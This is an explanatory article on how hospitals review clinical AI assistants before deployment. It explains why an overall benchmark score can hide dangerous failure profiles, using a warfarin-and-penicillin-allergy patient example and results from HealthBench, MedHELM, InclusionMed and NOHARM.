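# Deployment review of high-stakes clinical AI assistants: what to check beyond an overall benchmark score

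## What is a deployment review of a clinical AI assistant?

A clinical AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It answers clinical questions for doctors and nurses or drafts assessments and treatment plans for them. In a deployment review, a hospital or other institution decides whether its clinicians may use such a product, for which tasks, and on what conditions. Hospitals already make similar checks before they buy an infusion pump or add a drug to their approved list. Unlike a pump, which does one job, an assistant will answer almost any request fluently, and it may do one task well and the next one badly for the same patient.

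A single test result is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy an assistant, because an aggregate score averages results over many test cases or tasks. A review also needs the failure profile, which describes how often the assistant fails, how badly, in what way, and on which sub-tasks. Sub-tasks are separable parts of the work, such as listing a patient's current drugs or planning follow-up.

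### Kinds of assistant, and one example

The simplest kind of assistant is a general chatbot with no link to the hospital's records. The doctor types in a question along with whatever facts seem relevant. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) report for a meeting of the American Medical Association, describes clinicians using consumer tools, often without institutional oversight or any check on accuracy and privacy, when their employer offers nothing that meets their needs. A committee that reviews only products the hospital has bought will miss this use.

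A retrieval-based clinical tool searches guidelines, journals or drug references for passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer and cites them. The citations make the answer easier to check, but they can mislead. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test medical language models, describes audits in which models cited papers that were only loosely relevant or did not fully support the claim.

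Other assistants are built into the electronic health record and draw on the patient's notes, results and drug charts. According to DiMe, Stanford Health Care's conversational tools for querying patient records have reached thousands of clinicians and patients.

Consider an assistant of this last kind on a general medical ward. Each morning it reads a patient's record and drafts an assessment (what is wrong, what has changed) and a plan (tests, drugs, follow-up). The ward doctor edits the draft and signs it. Suppose a patient is a 76-year-old woman with pneumonia. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. She once had a severe reaction to penicillin, and her kidneys work poorly. The warfarin appears in a letter from her family doctor, the allergy is in its own field, and the kidney results are in the laboratory system. A sound draft depends on input tracking, which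 means keeping every relevant item of the record in use, with its correct value, date and status. The assistant must also notice when an input is missing. If the dose of a proposed antibiotic depends on her weight and nobody has recorded it, the assistant should note this in the draft.

### Who carries out the review

A hospital AI committee usually does the review. Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), and found that they generally recommended a committee of data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patient representatives. Joyce, Economou and Silcox describe in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) how Bryan Health, a US health system, divides the work further. A central workgroup first decides whether a proposed tool needs a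 full review. Five smaller groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics, then each apply their own 12-question assessment.

Joyce and colleagues also recommend separating the people who want a tool from the people who judge it. A deployment team, with one member who knows the clinical work and another who knows the software, prepares the case. A governance team examines it, and if possible no one sits on both teams. For the ward assistant, the head of general medicine might sit on the deployment team, while a pharmacist and a patient-safety officer from elsewhere in the hospital might sit on the governance team.

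The vendor supplies test results, describes known limitations and warns of later changes to the product. Regulators oversee some clinical AI tools. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, including some decision-support tools, and the EU regulates AI under its AI Act.

Much of the burden therefore falls on the hospital. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, explains why. Many AI tools have unmeasured effects on patients' health, because evaluation is extremely hard or because no rule requires it, and many are outside FDA oversight. The effects also depend heavily on the interface, the training of users and the setting, so a good result from the vendor's partner hospital is weak evidence about a ward with different record-keeping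 and fewer doctors. On top of the licence, the hospital pays for training, digital infrastructure, maintenance and monitoring, and insurers reimburse little of that extra cost.

The cost of a deployment review is hardest on small hospitals. In the Harvard Gazette interview *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, I. Glenn Cohen, who directs a centre for health law at Harvard Law School, reported hearing from people in major hospital systems that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. This figure is second-hand and comes from large institutions, so it is only a rough guide, but Cohen's argument doesn't depend on the exact sum. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and if each must repeat the same evaluation without sharing what it learns, much of the money is wasted and some hospitals will go without. Those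 hospitals may be where an assistant could help most, because they have few specialists. Cohen would prefer more central evaluation and more sharing, but accepts that some questions about implementation have to be answered on site.

Hospitals vary in how well they review AI tools. Hussein and colleagues note that most US hospitals use predictive models, an older family of AI tools that estimate risks, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that most health systems have some AI governance, but that many need to strengthen it if it is to block bad decisions.

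### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

Two organisations have tried to give American hospitals a common starting point. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits hospitals, announced a partnership in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. Their first joint product, Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, followed that September. It has seven elements:

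- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Under the recommendations, a hospital should find out before buying a tool how the vendor tested it for its intended use, how the vendor examined bias, and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also tell patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and give its governing board regular updates. Cohen thought the recommendations were good but probably infeasible for many hospital systems if taken seriously.

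More detailed material came in 2026. On 27 May, CHAI (2026) released governance playbooks in eight areas, which more than 150 people working on health AI helped write. Days later, the Joint Commission opened a voluntary certification based on five areas of practice. It certifies organisations and does not validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

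The distinction between organisation and product matters for a review because a certificate is evidence that a hospital has oversight, training and monitoring in place, but not that the ward assistant will account for a patient's warfarin. Angus and colleagues had made a related complaint that most standards for responsible AI concern safety monitoring or compliance with procedures, and few address whether patients end up better off.

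### The stages of a review

No single sequence binds every hospital, but the published schemes overlap enough to give a typical path.

The review begins with a request and a statement of intended use. A statement such as "Drafts daily assessments and plans for adult medical inpatients, for a doctor to check before they enter the record" lets the committee identify which patients, users and outputs to examine, whereas "Supports clinicians" is too vague to test. Intended use is harder to define for general-purpose models because people can use them for nearly anything. Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining the permitted range of uses and assessing safety and performance across it.

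The committee then reviews the vendor's evidence to find out which patients and tasks the tests covered, what went wrong, and which version of the product the vendor tested. Some vendors supply a model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, data, performance and limits.

The hospital next tests the assistant on its own past patient records. Clinicians judge the drafts, ideally by comparing them with the decisions the hospital's doctors made at the time. Past records are especially useful because reviewers know what happened to the patient afterwards. Their drawback is that they are more complete than the information doctors have when making decisions, when blood results may still be pending and the admission note unfinished.

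In a silent run, the assistant works on live cases, but nobody giving care sees its output. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community health centres, places this step before any pilot, and Hussein and colleagues list silent monitoring among the recommendations that several frameworks share. A silent run lets reviewers find bad drafts before any reaches a patient, but it does not show what doctors would have done with them.

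That requires a limited pilot, perhaps on two wards for a few months. Reviewers can watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and for practical problems such as drafts that arrive after the ward round. Practical problems are common. DiMe estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and finds that the model's performance alone is rarely the cause. Tools fail because they disrupt established work, need manual data entry or depend on fragmented data.

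If the pilot goes well, the committee can approve the assistant with conditions. These might exclude pregnant patients, require a pharmacist to check every drug change, or withhold access from doctors until they have completed training. Joyce and colleagues want a named person responsible for each safety task, and a plan for pausing the tool that sets out how staff will work without it, so that care continues.

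Monitoring follows approval, and should be more frequent the more directly a tool influences clinical decisions. A vendor's update can suddenly change the assistant's behaviour, and a significant update may require another review.

### What makes a use high-stakes

How thorough the review should be depends on what the tool is allowed to do. Ye and colleagues sort medical language models into four levels of autonomy and argue that hospitals should demand more evidence for models at higher levels.

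| Level | What the system may do | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medical matters in general, with no advice about a particular patient | Explain what warfarin does |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, organise and summarise information | List the woman's current drugs from her record |
| L2, decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient, without acting | Propose an antibiotic for her pneumonia |
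| L3, supervised agent | Plan steps and use other software to prepare actions for approval | Draft the prescription and queue it for signature |

At L0 and L1, reviewers mainly check whether the output is faithful to the facts. At L2, they should also test whether the reasoning stays consistent, whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it defers when unsure, and how often it breaks guidelines or ignores reasons against a treatment. At L3, they should also check that every software action is correct and that there is a record of who approved it. The ward assistant works at both L1 and L2, and a vendor could move it to L3 by adding a button that queues orders.

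The levels are cumulative, so a tool at one level inherits the problems of the levels below it. If the drug list (L1) omits warfarin, the antibiotic advice (L2) is based on incomplete information, however good the reasoning. For the same reason, a low level does not make a use safe. A doctor who relies only on an incomplete drug list can do as much harm as one who follows a bad recommendation.

Risk also depends on more than autonomy. CHAI has hospitals rate a tool on other factors, including its closeness to patients, the consequences of failure, the vulnerability of the patients, the time available to intervene if the output is wrong, and human review. The ward assistant rates high-risk for closeness to patients because a professional uses it in forming a clinical judgement. It rates low-risk for human review, provided that a relevant expert always checks the output before anyone acts.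 That low rating may understate the risk. DiMe points out that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee real oversight, which takes time, information and the authority to overrule the system. A doctor with 20 drafts to sign before ten o'clock may lack the time and information to check them properly.

### Errors, and how reviewers count them

An omission error is a failure to include something the output should contain. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding, so a plan that starts the woman on it without ordering extra clotting tests contains an omission error. A commission error is a wrong or harmful statement or recommendation, such as recommending amoxicillin, a penicillin, for a patient with her allergy. The doctor can see the amoxicillin on the screen and question it, but has to think of the missing clotting tests unprompted.

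When the right answer is a list, precision and recall measure the two kinds of error, wrong items and missing items. Precision is the share of the items in the output that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that the output includes.

precision = correct items listed ÷ all items listed

recall = correct items listed ÷ all items that belong on the list

Suppose the woman takes ten drugs, and the draft lists six of them plus two she stopped last year. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. The two stopped drugs are commission errors, and the four missing ones are omission errors. A draft that listed only one drug, correctly, would have 100% precision but 10% recall, so a list can be dangerously incomplete even when its precision is high.

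Because a treatment plan is more than a simple list, reviewers mark it with a rubric, a set of specific criteria written for the case. For the pneumonia patient, these might include "orders a clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic" and "avoids penicillins". Severity weighting counts an error more heavily the more harm it could do. A safety cap limits the result whenever the plan fails a critical criterion, so a plan containing amoxicillin cannot pass even if its follow-up section is good.

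Marking thousands of drafts by hand takes more clinicians' time than most hospitals can spare, so many researchers use a model grader, also called an LLM judge. This is a language model that marks another model's output, for instance by deciding whether a draft orders the clotting test. Ye and colleagues report that such graders can match human preferences well in aggregate but tend to favour longer answers and the output of models like themselves, and they recommend regular spot-checks by people. Graders can also be too strict. For example, one might fail a sound plan because it uses "INR", the usual name for the clotting test, where the rubric uses "clotting test". Such errors raise the grader's false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that a check wrongly flags.

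## What does an overall benchmark score show, and what can it hide?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed method of marking the answers. Developers run a model on the whole set and usually publish one number, which makes it easy to compare products and follow progress from year to year. The number is a weighted mean. Write sₖ for the assistant's pass rate on sub-task k, and wₖ for the weight of that sub-task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score S is then

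S = Σ wₖ × sₖ

When every test case counts equally, wₖ is simply the share of the cases that belong to sub-task k.

Suppose 5% of the cases test whether a plan respects the patient's drug allergies. An assistant passes 20% of those cases and 97% of all the others. Its score is

S = 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.0100 + 0.9215 ≈ 93.2%

A committee that saw only this figure would probably think well of an assistant that gets allergies wrong four times in five. Those errors lower the overall score by less than four points, from the 97% it would have scored if it had handled allergies as well as everything else.

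Now suppose that another 5% of the cases test minor advice, such as when to start walking again after an illness. Assistant A passes 20% of the minor-advice cases and 97% of the rest, including allergies. Assistant B passes 20% of the allergy cases and 97% of the rest. Both score 93.2%. A's errors would irritate the doctors on the ward, but B would eventually propose amoxicillin for the woman with the penicillin reaction. If the score is weighted by severity, so that each allergy case counts ten times as much as any other case, A scores 94.3% and B scores 70.4%. The factor of ten is a judgement, and whoever chooses it has to justify it.

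Real models can also perform best on the criteria that matter least. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a test by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 marking criteria and weighted each criterion by clinical importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. This shows that a dangerous answer can score well on an unweighted checklist, although five hard scenarios can't establish a failure rate for an ordinary ward.

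The weights also depend on which patients the test contains. If allergies matter in 20% of the hospital's cases instead of 5%, the first assistant's expected score falls to 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.97 = 81.6%, although the assistant has not changed. A hospital can calculate the expected score for its own patients if the vendor supplies pass rates by sub-task, but not from the aggregate score alone.

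### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on conversations about health instead of exam questions. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and assembled 5,000 conversations, each ending in a question for the model to answer. The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A response gains up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. The score for a conversation is the points earned as a share of the points available. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

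A points system is better than counting every criterion equally, but points for good items can offset the penalty for a bad one. Suppose a rubric for the pneumonia patient gives 10 points for ordering the clotting test, 5 for explaining the choice of antibiotic and 5 for setting a follow-up date, and deducts 10 for recommending a penicillin. A plan that does all four, including recommending a penicillin, earns 10 of the 20 available points. A plan that only orders the clotting test and avoids penicillins also earns 10. Only a safety cap would fail the first plan without affecting the second.

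In April 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the kind of question clinicians ask at work. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between doctors and a chatbot, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark. The tasks cover 26 specialties and include care consultations, documentation and medical research. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so the scoring adjusts for length.

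The test deliberately overrepresents hard cases. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of ward drafts would be bad. An unrepresentative case mix can make an assistant look either worse or better than it would be in use.

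At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. Without the clinical product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own products on it, which is a reason to want independent results. The 11-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.4 also shows that a score for the underlying model may not hold for the product a vendor builds on it, so a hospital's review needs a score for the product.

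### Independent results from November 2026

The InclusionMed Collaboration, an open evaluation project, tested 22 newer models and published the results in *InclusionMed* (2026). Its overall Index is the unweighted mean of five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 49.1 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 48.9.

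Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied on the Index, but on HealthBench Professional's safety and ethics tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 58.9 and Fable 5.1 scored 48.4. The gap was wider in psychiatry, at 64.6 against 45.4. Lower in the ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were less than a point apart on the Index, yet scored 59.9 and 21.0 on safety and ethics. Some of these categories contain few tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of nearly 39 points.

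The ten highest-ranked models did best at communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1, compared with 55.5 for clinical decision-making, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. A vendor's product that the committee finds pleasant to read may therefore be weaker at these other tasks.

The Index's weights also don't suit a ward assistant. Each benchmark counts for 20%, whatever its size. One has 22 computing tasks from medical research, while HealthBench Professional has 525 clinicians' questions, so each research task affects the Index about 24 times as much as each clinician's question. Of the 1,034 tasks in all five benchmarks, only seven are mainly about follow-up and monitoring, which the ward assistant must plan every day. The project could identify a country for 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

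A model's performance can also look different depending on whether the score counts individual checks or whole tasks. PhysicianBench, another of the five, gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated patient record and checks 670 separate points. A model passes a task only if it passes every check in it. In the same runs, the ten leading models together passed about 86% of the individual checks, but their median score for whole tasks was 50%. The whole-task score is more relevant to a doctor who will sign the whole plan, though a small lapse in documentation fails a task just as a wrong drug does.

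### MedHELM

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Stanford, started from a list of the work people do in healthcare. Twenty-nine clinicians helped expand the list from 98 tasks to 121, in five categories: clinical decision support, clinical notes, patient communication, medical research and administration. The team then found or built benchmarks for every part of the list. Software checks the answer when a task has one right answer, and three models grade free-text answers against a rubric.

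The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), covers 37 benchmarks and gives each model two overall numbers. The macro-average is the plain mean of the model's scores on all the benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins when it is paired with each other model on each benchmark. The gap between OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro looks modest in macro-average (0.77 versus 0.68) but much larger in win rate (66% versus 23%).

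A win rate measures a model's rank relative to the other models compared. Adding several weak models raises every strong model's win rate without making any of them safer. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the public ranking with a win rate of 0.703, according to the Good Judgment Open forecasting question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). That figure means that GPT-5 won about 70% of its comparisons, not that it did 70% of tasks correctly.

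MedHELM's results by category are more useful to a hospital than an overall score. The nine models in the journal version scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical notes and 0.76 to 0.89 on patient communication, but 0.63 to 0.77 on decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Newer models have overtaken all nine, so these scores are out of date. The ward assistant both summarises the record and recommends treatment, so its reviewers need separate scores for notes and decision support. Coverage is still limited in places, since 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

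### Saturation and leaked test items

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The InclusionMed team treated a benchmark as saturated if the top three models in its trial each scored at least 85 out of 100, and excluded three tests of medical knowledge for this reason. It also dropped the original HealthBench, which was only about eighteen months old, because the scores of eight models, from flagships to much smaller ones, had a standard deviation of no more than four points.

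MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, is also saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page. Another test in the same release is unsaturated, according to the lab's *MedHELM EHRSQL* page. It asks models to turn a clinician's question into a query that a records database can run. If two vendors both report 96% on MedQA, those scores give a committee no reason to prefer either product and don't show which one can find a patient's latest kidney result.

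Leakage means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Developers gather training text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted, so a model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Outsiders can rarely measure how much this raises a score, because they can't inspect the training data. The MedHELM team keeps 14 of its datasets private and runs submitted models on them itself. Comparing a model's results on the private and public sets gives some idea of how well it performs on cases that were not in its training data.

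Keeping a test private offers only partial protection if its source material is public. InclusionMed's diagnostic test is private, but the team adapted its 312 cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a model may have been trained on the original reports. Testing on a hospital's own recent records is safer, provided the vendor has never had access to them.

### Exam questions and real patients

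Even a fresh, unsaturated test can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Without construct validity, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks. Licensing exams were designed for people, who also spend years on wards under supervision before they can practise alone. An exam score can therefore be a poor sign of a model's readiness even if it is a fair sign of a young doctor's.

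In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' performance on MedQA exam questions predicts their performance on real patients. They used questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten doctors' notes with that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They compared how models did on the exam questions and on the matching patients. They also calculated α, the chance that a model is right about a real case given that it answered the matching exam question correctly. If the exam predicted performance perfectly, α would be 100%.

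| Model | Exam questions correct | Matched real cases correct | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |

For GPT-4, a correct exam answer raised the chance of being right about a matching patient only from 28% to 29%. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-4 scoring 17 points higher than Llama 3 on the exam but 20 points lower on the real cases.

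Some of the gap comes from MedQA's multiple-choice format, since a patient's notes don't list possible answers. All the models did worse on MedQA itself when the researchers added more options. Real notes also mention many more medical concepts, most of them irrelevant to the decision, and MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis relative to treatment. The numbers are less certain because GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, and because a shared drug or diagnosis is a crude way to match a patient to a question. The models are also several generations old, so the 28% is not a sound basis for judging a current product. The lasting finding is that an exam's predictive value needs to be measured, and that a hospital can do this locally without sharing its records.

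*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, screened 3,917 records and found 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on benchmarks of medical knowledge but 45% to 69% on benchmarks that imitate practice. Their scores were lowest on safety assessments, at 40% to 50%.

The reviewers did not pool the results behind these ranges, because the benchmarks use different measures and 10 of the 39 reported too little about their methods for a full quality assessment. The practice group includes both a 60% score on HealthBench, which is a share of rubric points, and a 69.67% success rate on MedAgentBench, where a model carries out tasks in a simulated record system. The difference between the groups' scores therefore does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from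 exam questions to clinical work. The review is better evidence that the kinds of test are not interchangeable.

Newer models score higher on both tests, but the two tests still give different results. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study described by eMarketer in *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions and 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, scored 89.6% and 62.6%, so it trailed Gemini by about 8 points on the exam and about 17 in the conversations. OpenAI's GPT scored below Gemini on the exam but had the highest conversation score, 88.0%.

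Ye and colleagues treat exam scores as a quick first check on whether a model has broad medical knowledge. A poor score is a good reason to stop the review early, but most of the review still has to be done after a good one.

### Studies in which models outperform physicians

The best evidence for high scores comes from studies that test models and physicians on the same cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and debate what to do next. MAI-DxO starts with the patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time until it reaches a diagnosis. This process is much closer to clinical work than choosing from five options.

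IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests that MAI-DxO chose would have cost between a third and half as much as those the physicians chose.

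Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of testing by about $3,000 per case. It raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The panel brought no significant gain in the emergency cases.

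Jiang and colleagues summarise five experiments in which Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a baseline of several hundred physicians. They covered listing possible diagnoses, showing the reasoning behind them, deciding what could be wrong at triage, estimating probabilities, and choosing how to manage a patient. Expert physicians judged the answers with validated scales. The researchers also compared second opinions from the model and from physicians in the emergency department of a major teaching hospital. The model matched or exceeded the physicians at triage from text and at reasoning under uncertainty. It worked from text alone, so it couldn't see how ill a patient looked.

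These studies show that current models can diagnose from written information better than many generalists, on both unusual and fairly ordinary cases. A committee can no longer reject an assistant by arguing that such software cannot reason about patients. It should also compare the assistant's mistakes with those doctors make without it. If the physicians in the Microsoft study missed more than half of the emergency diagnoses, refusing a good tool could also harm patients.

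The size of the advantage is less certain. The physicians in the Microsoft study worked alone, and UA.News notes that the comparison did not include specialists, who would normally see such difficult cases. Test conditions also affected the physicians' scores considerably. Without reference materials, they scored only about 22% on the difficult cases, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*. In the simulation, another AI agent answered MAI-DxO's questions from existing case files, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), but patients provide information in a less orderly way. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'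 decisions.

The larger problem for the ward assistant is that diagnostic accuracy covers only part of its job. A system could recognise the woman's pneumonia and still overlook her warfarin or allergy. An accuracy of 80.3% also doesn't show how serious the errors in the other 19.7% were. Reviewers have to read the failures to distinguish near misses from diagnoses that would have sent a patient home with a heart attack.

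## How often does an assistant leave out something that matters?

When reviewers read an assistant's failures, they notice errors in what it wrote more easily than they notice omissions. To count omissions, they must decide, before looking at any draft, what a good plan for each patient would contain and how much harm could follow if each item were missing.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this for 100 real cases in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). The team revised the NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark in mid-2026, with newer models and a new scoring method.

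### The NOHARM cases

Primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care can send a written question about a patient to a specialist, who reads the record and replies without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues chose 100 of 16,399 such electronic consultations, ten from each of ten specialties. In one, a doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma could continue taking nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion of it.

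The team then listed things a doctor might do in each case, sensible or not. Eight language models proposed options, and physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest. That left 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. An action that none of the eight models proposed may be missing from the list, in which case an assistant isn't penalized for leaving it out. The benchmark may therefore undercount omissions.

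The 2026 version adds ten altered versions of each case, 1,000 in all, to test whether an assistant gives consistent advice when the same case is presented differently. With the originals, that makes 1,100 test items, but they provide less information than 1,100 separate patients would because an assistant that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 when results for versions of a case are no more alike than results for unrelated cases and 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula, 1,100 items in groups of 11 are then equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. The team accounted for this by resampling whole cases when it calculated margins of error.

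### How the score works

The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings above 6 mean a plan should include the action, and ratings below 4 mean it should not. The further a rating is from 5, the middle of the scale, the more severe the error if a plan gets that action wrong.

| Rating | What the plan should do | Possible harm if it does the opposite | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Include the action | Severe | 24 |
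| 8 | Include the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Include the action | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Either, as the benefit is uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Leave the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Leave the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Leave the action out | Severe | 24 |

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the systems, so the weights don't mean that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

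The assistant writes its plan in free text, and a model grader matches the plan to the list. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit. The score then uses weighted versions of precision and recall:

weighted precision = weight of appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all listed actions in the plan

weighted recall = weight of appropriate actions in the plan ÷ weight of all appropriate actions on the list

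F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A drug list with 100% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of 18%.

Suppose the list for the woman with pneumonia contains ten appropriate actions. Two are rated 9: starting an antibiotic she can safely take, and ordering clotting tests within days. Three, such as repeating her kidney tests, are rated 8, and five, such as advising her when to start walking again, are rated 7. Their total weight is 2 × 24 + 3 × 8 + 5 × 1 = 77. The assistant's plan includes every action on the list except the clotting tests, and all its recommendations are right.

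weighted precision = 53 ÷ 53 = 100%

weighted recall = 53 ÷ 77 ≈ 68.8%

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.688 ÷ 1.688 ≈ 81.5%

The plan covers nine of the ten actions, which gives it an F1 of 94.7% when every action counts equally. Weighting the actions by severity lowers the F1 by 13 points, to about 82%. If the plan had left out the walking advice instead, its weighted F1 would be 99.3%.

The plan still scores a respectable 81.5%, even though it could lead to a fatal bleed, because its perfect precision raises the score. The team therefore also reports the share of cases in which a plan contains at least one severe error, and this plan would count towards it.

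The formula also penalises an omission slightly more than a commission error of the same severity. Suppose another plan includes all ten actions but adds ibuprofen, which can cause severe bleeding in someone on warfarin and has a rating of 1. Its precision is 77 ÷ 101, or 76.2%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 86.5%. A committee that worries more about wrong orders than missing ones should ask for precision and recall separately.

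### Severe errors, and the comparison with doing nothing

The 2026 results cover 20 general models and four retrieval-based clinical tools. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The harm ratings describe what could happen if someone followed the advice, and the team warns against reading them as rates of injury in real care.

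For comparison, the team scored a policy of reassuring every patient and ordering nothing. That policy carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, all of it through omission. The worst system reduced that risk by only about a third, and the best by more than nine tenths. However, inaction is a weak baseline, because the alternative on a ward is a doctor working without the assistant. The team made that comparison in a separate randomised trial.

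Even a system with no medical knowledge would probably make more severe errors by omission than by harmful action, because many cases offer more ways to miss something vital than to do something seriously harmful. In the first version of NOHARM, omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors for a control that picked actions at random, and 76.6% for the 31 models. The high share of omissions therefore partly reflects the make-up of the cases, but the models' share was still higher than random choice produced.

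Other tests have found similar results. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of 30 models, though the margin varied by phase of care. In a test of long answers that is almost entirely non-medical, Jiang and colleagues report that omissions account for about two-thirds of the weakest models' failures and over a quarter of the strongest models'.

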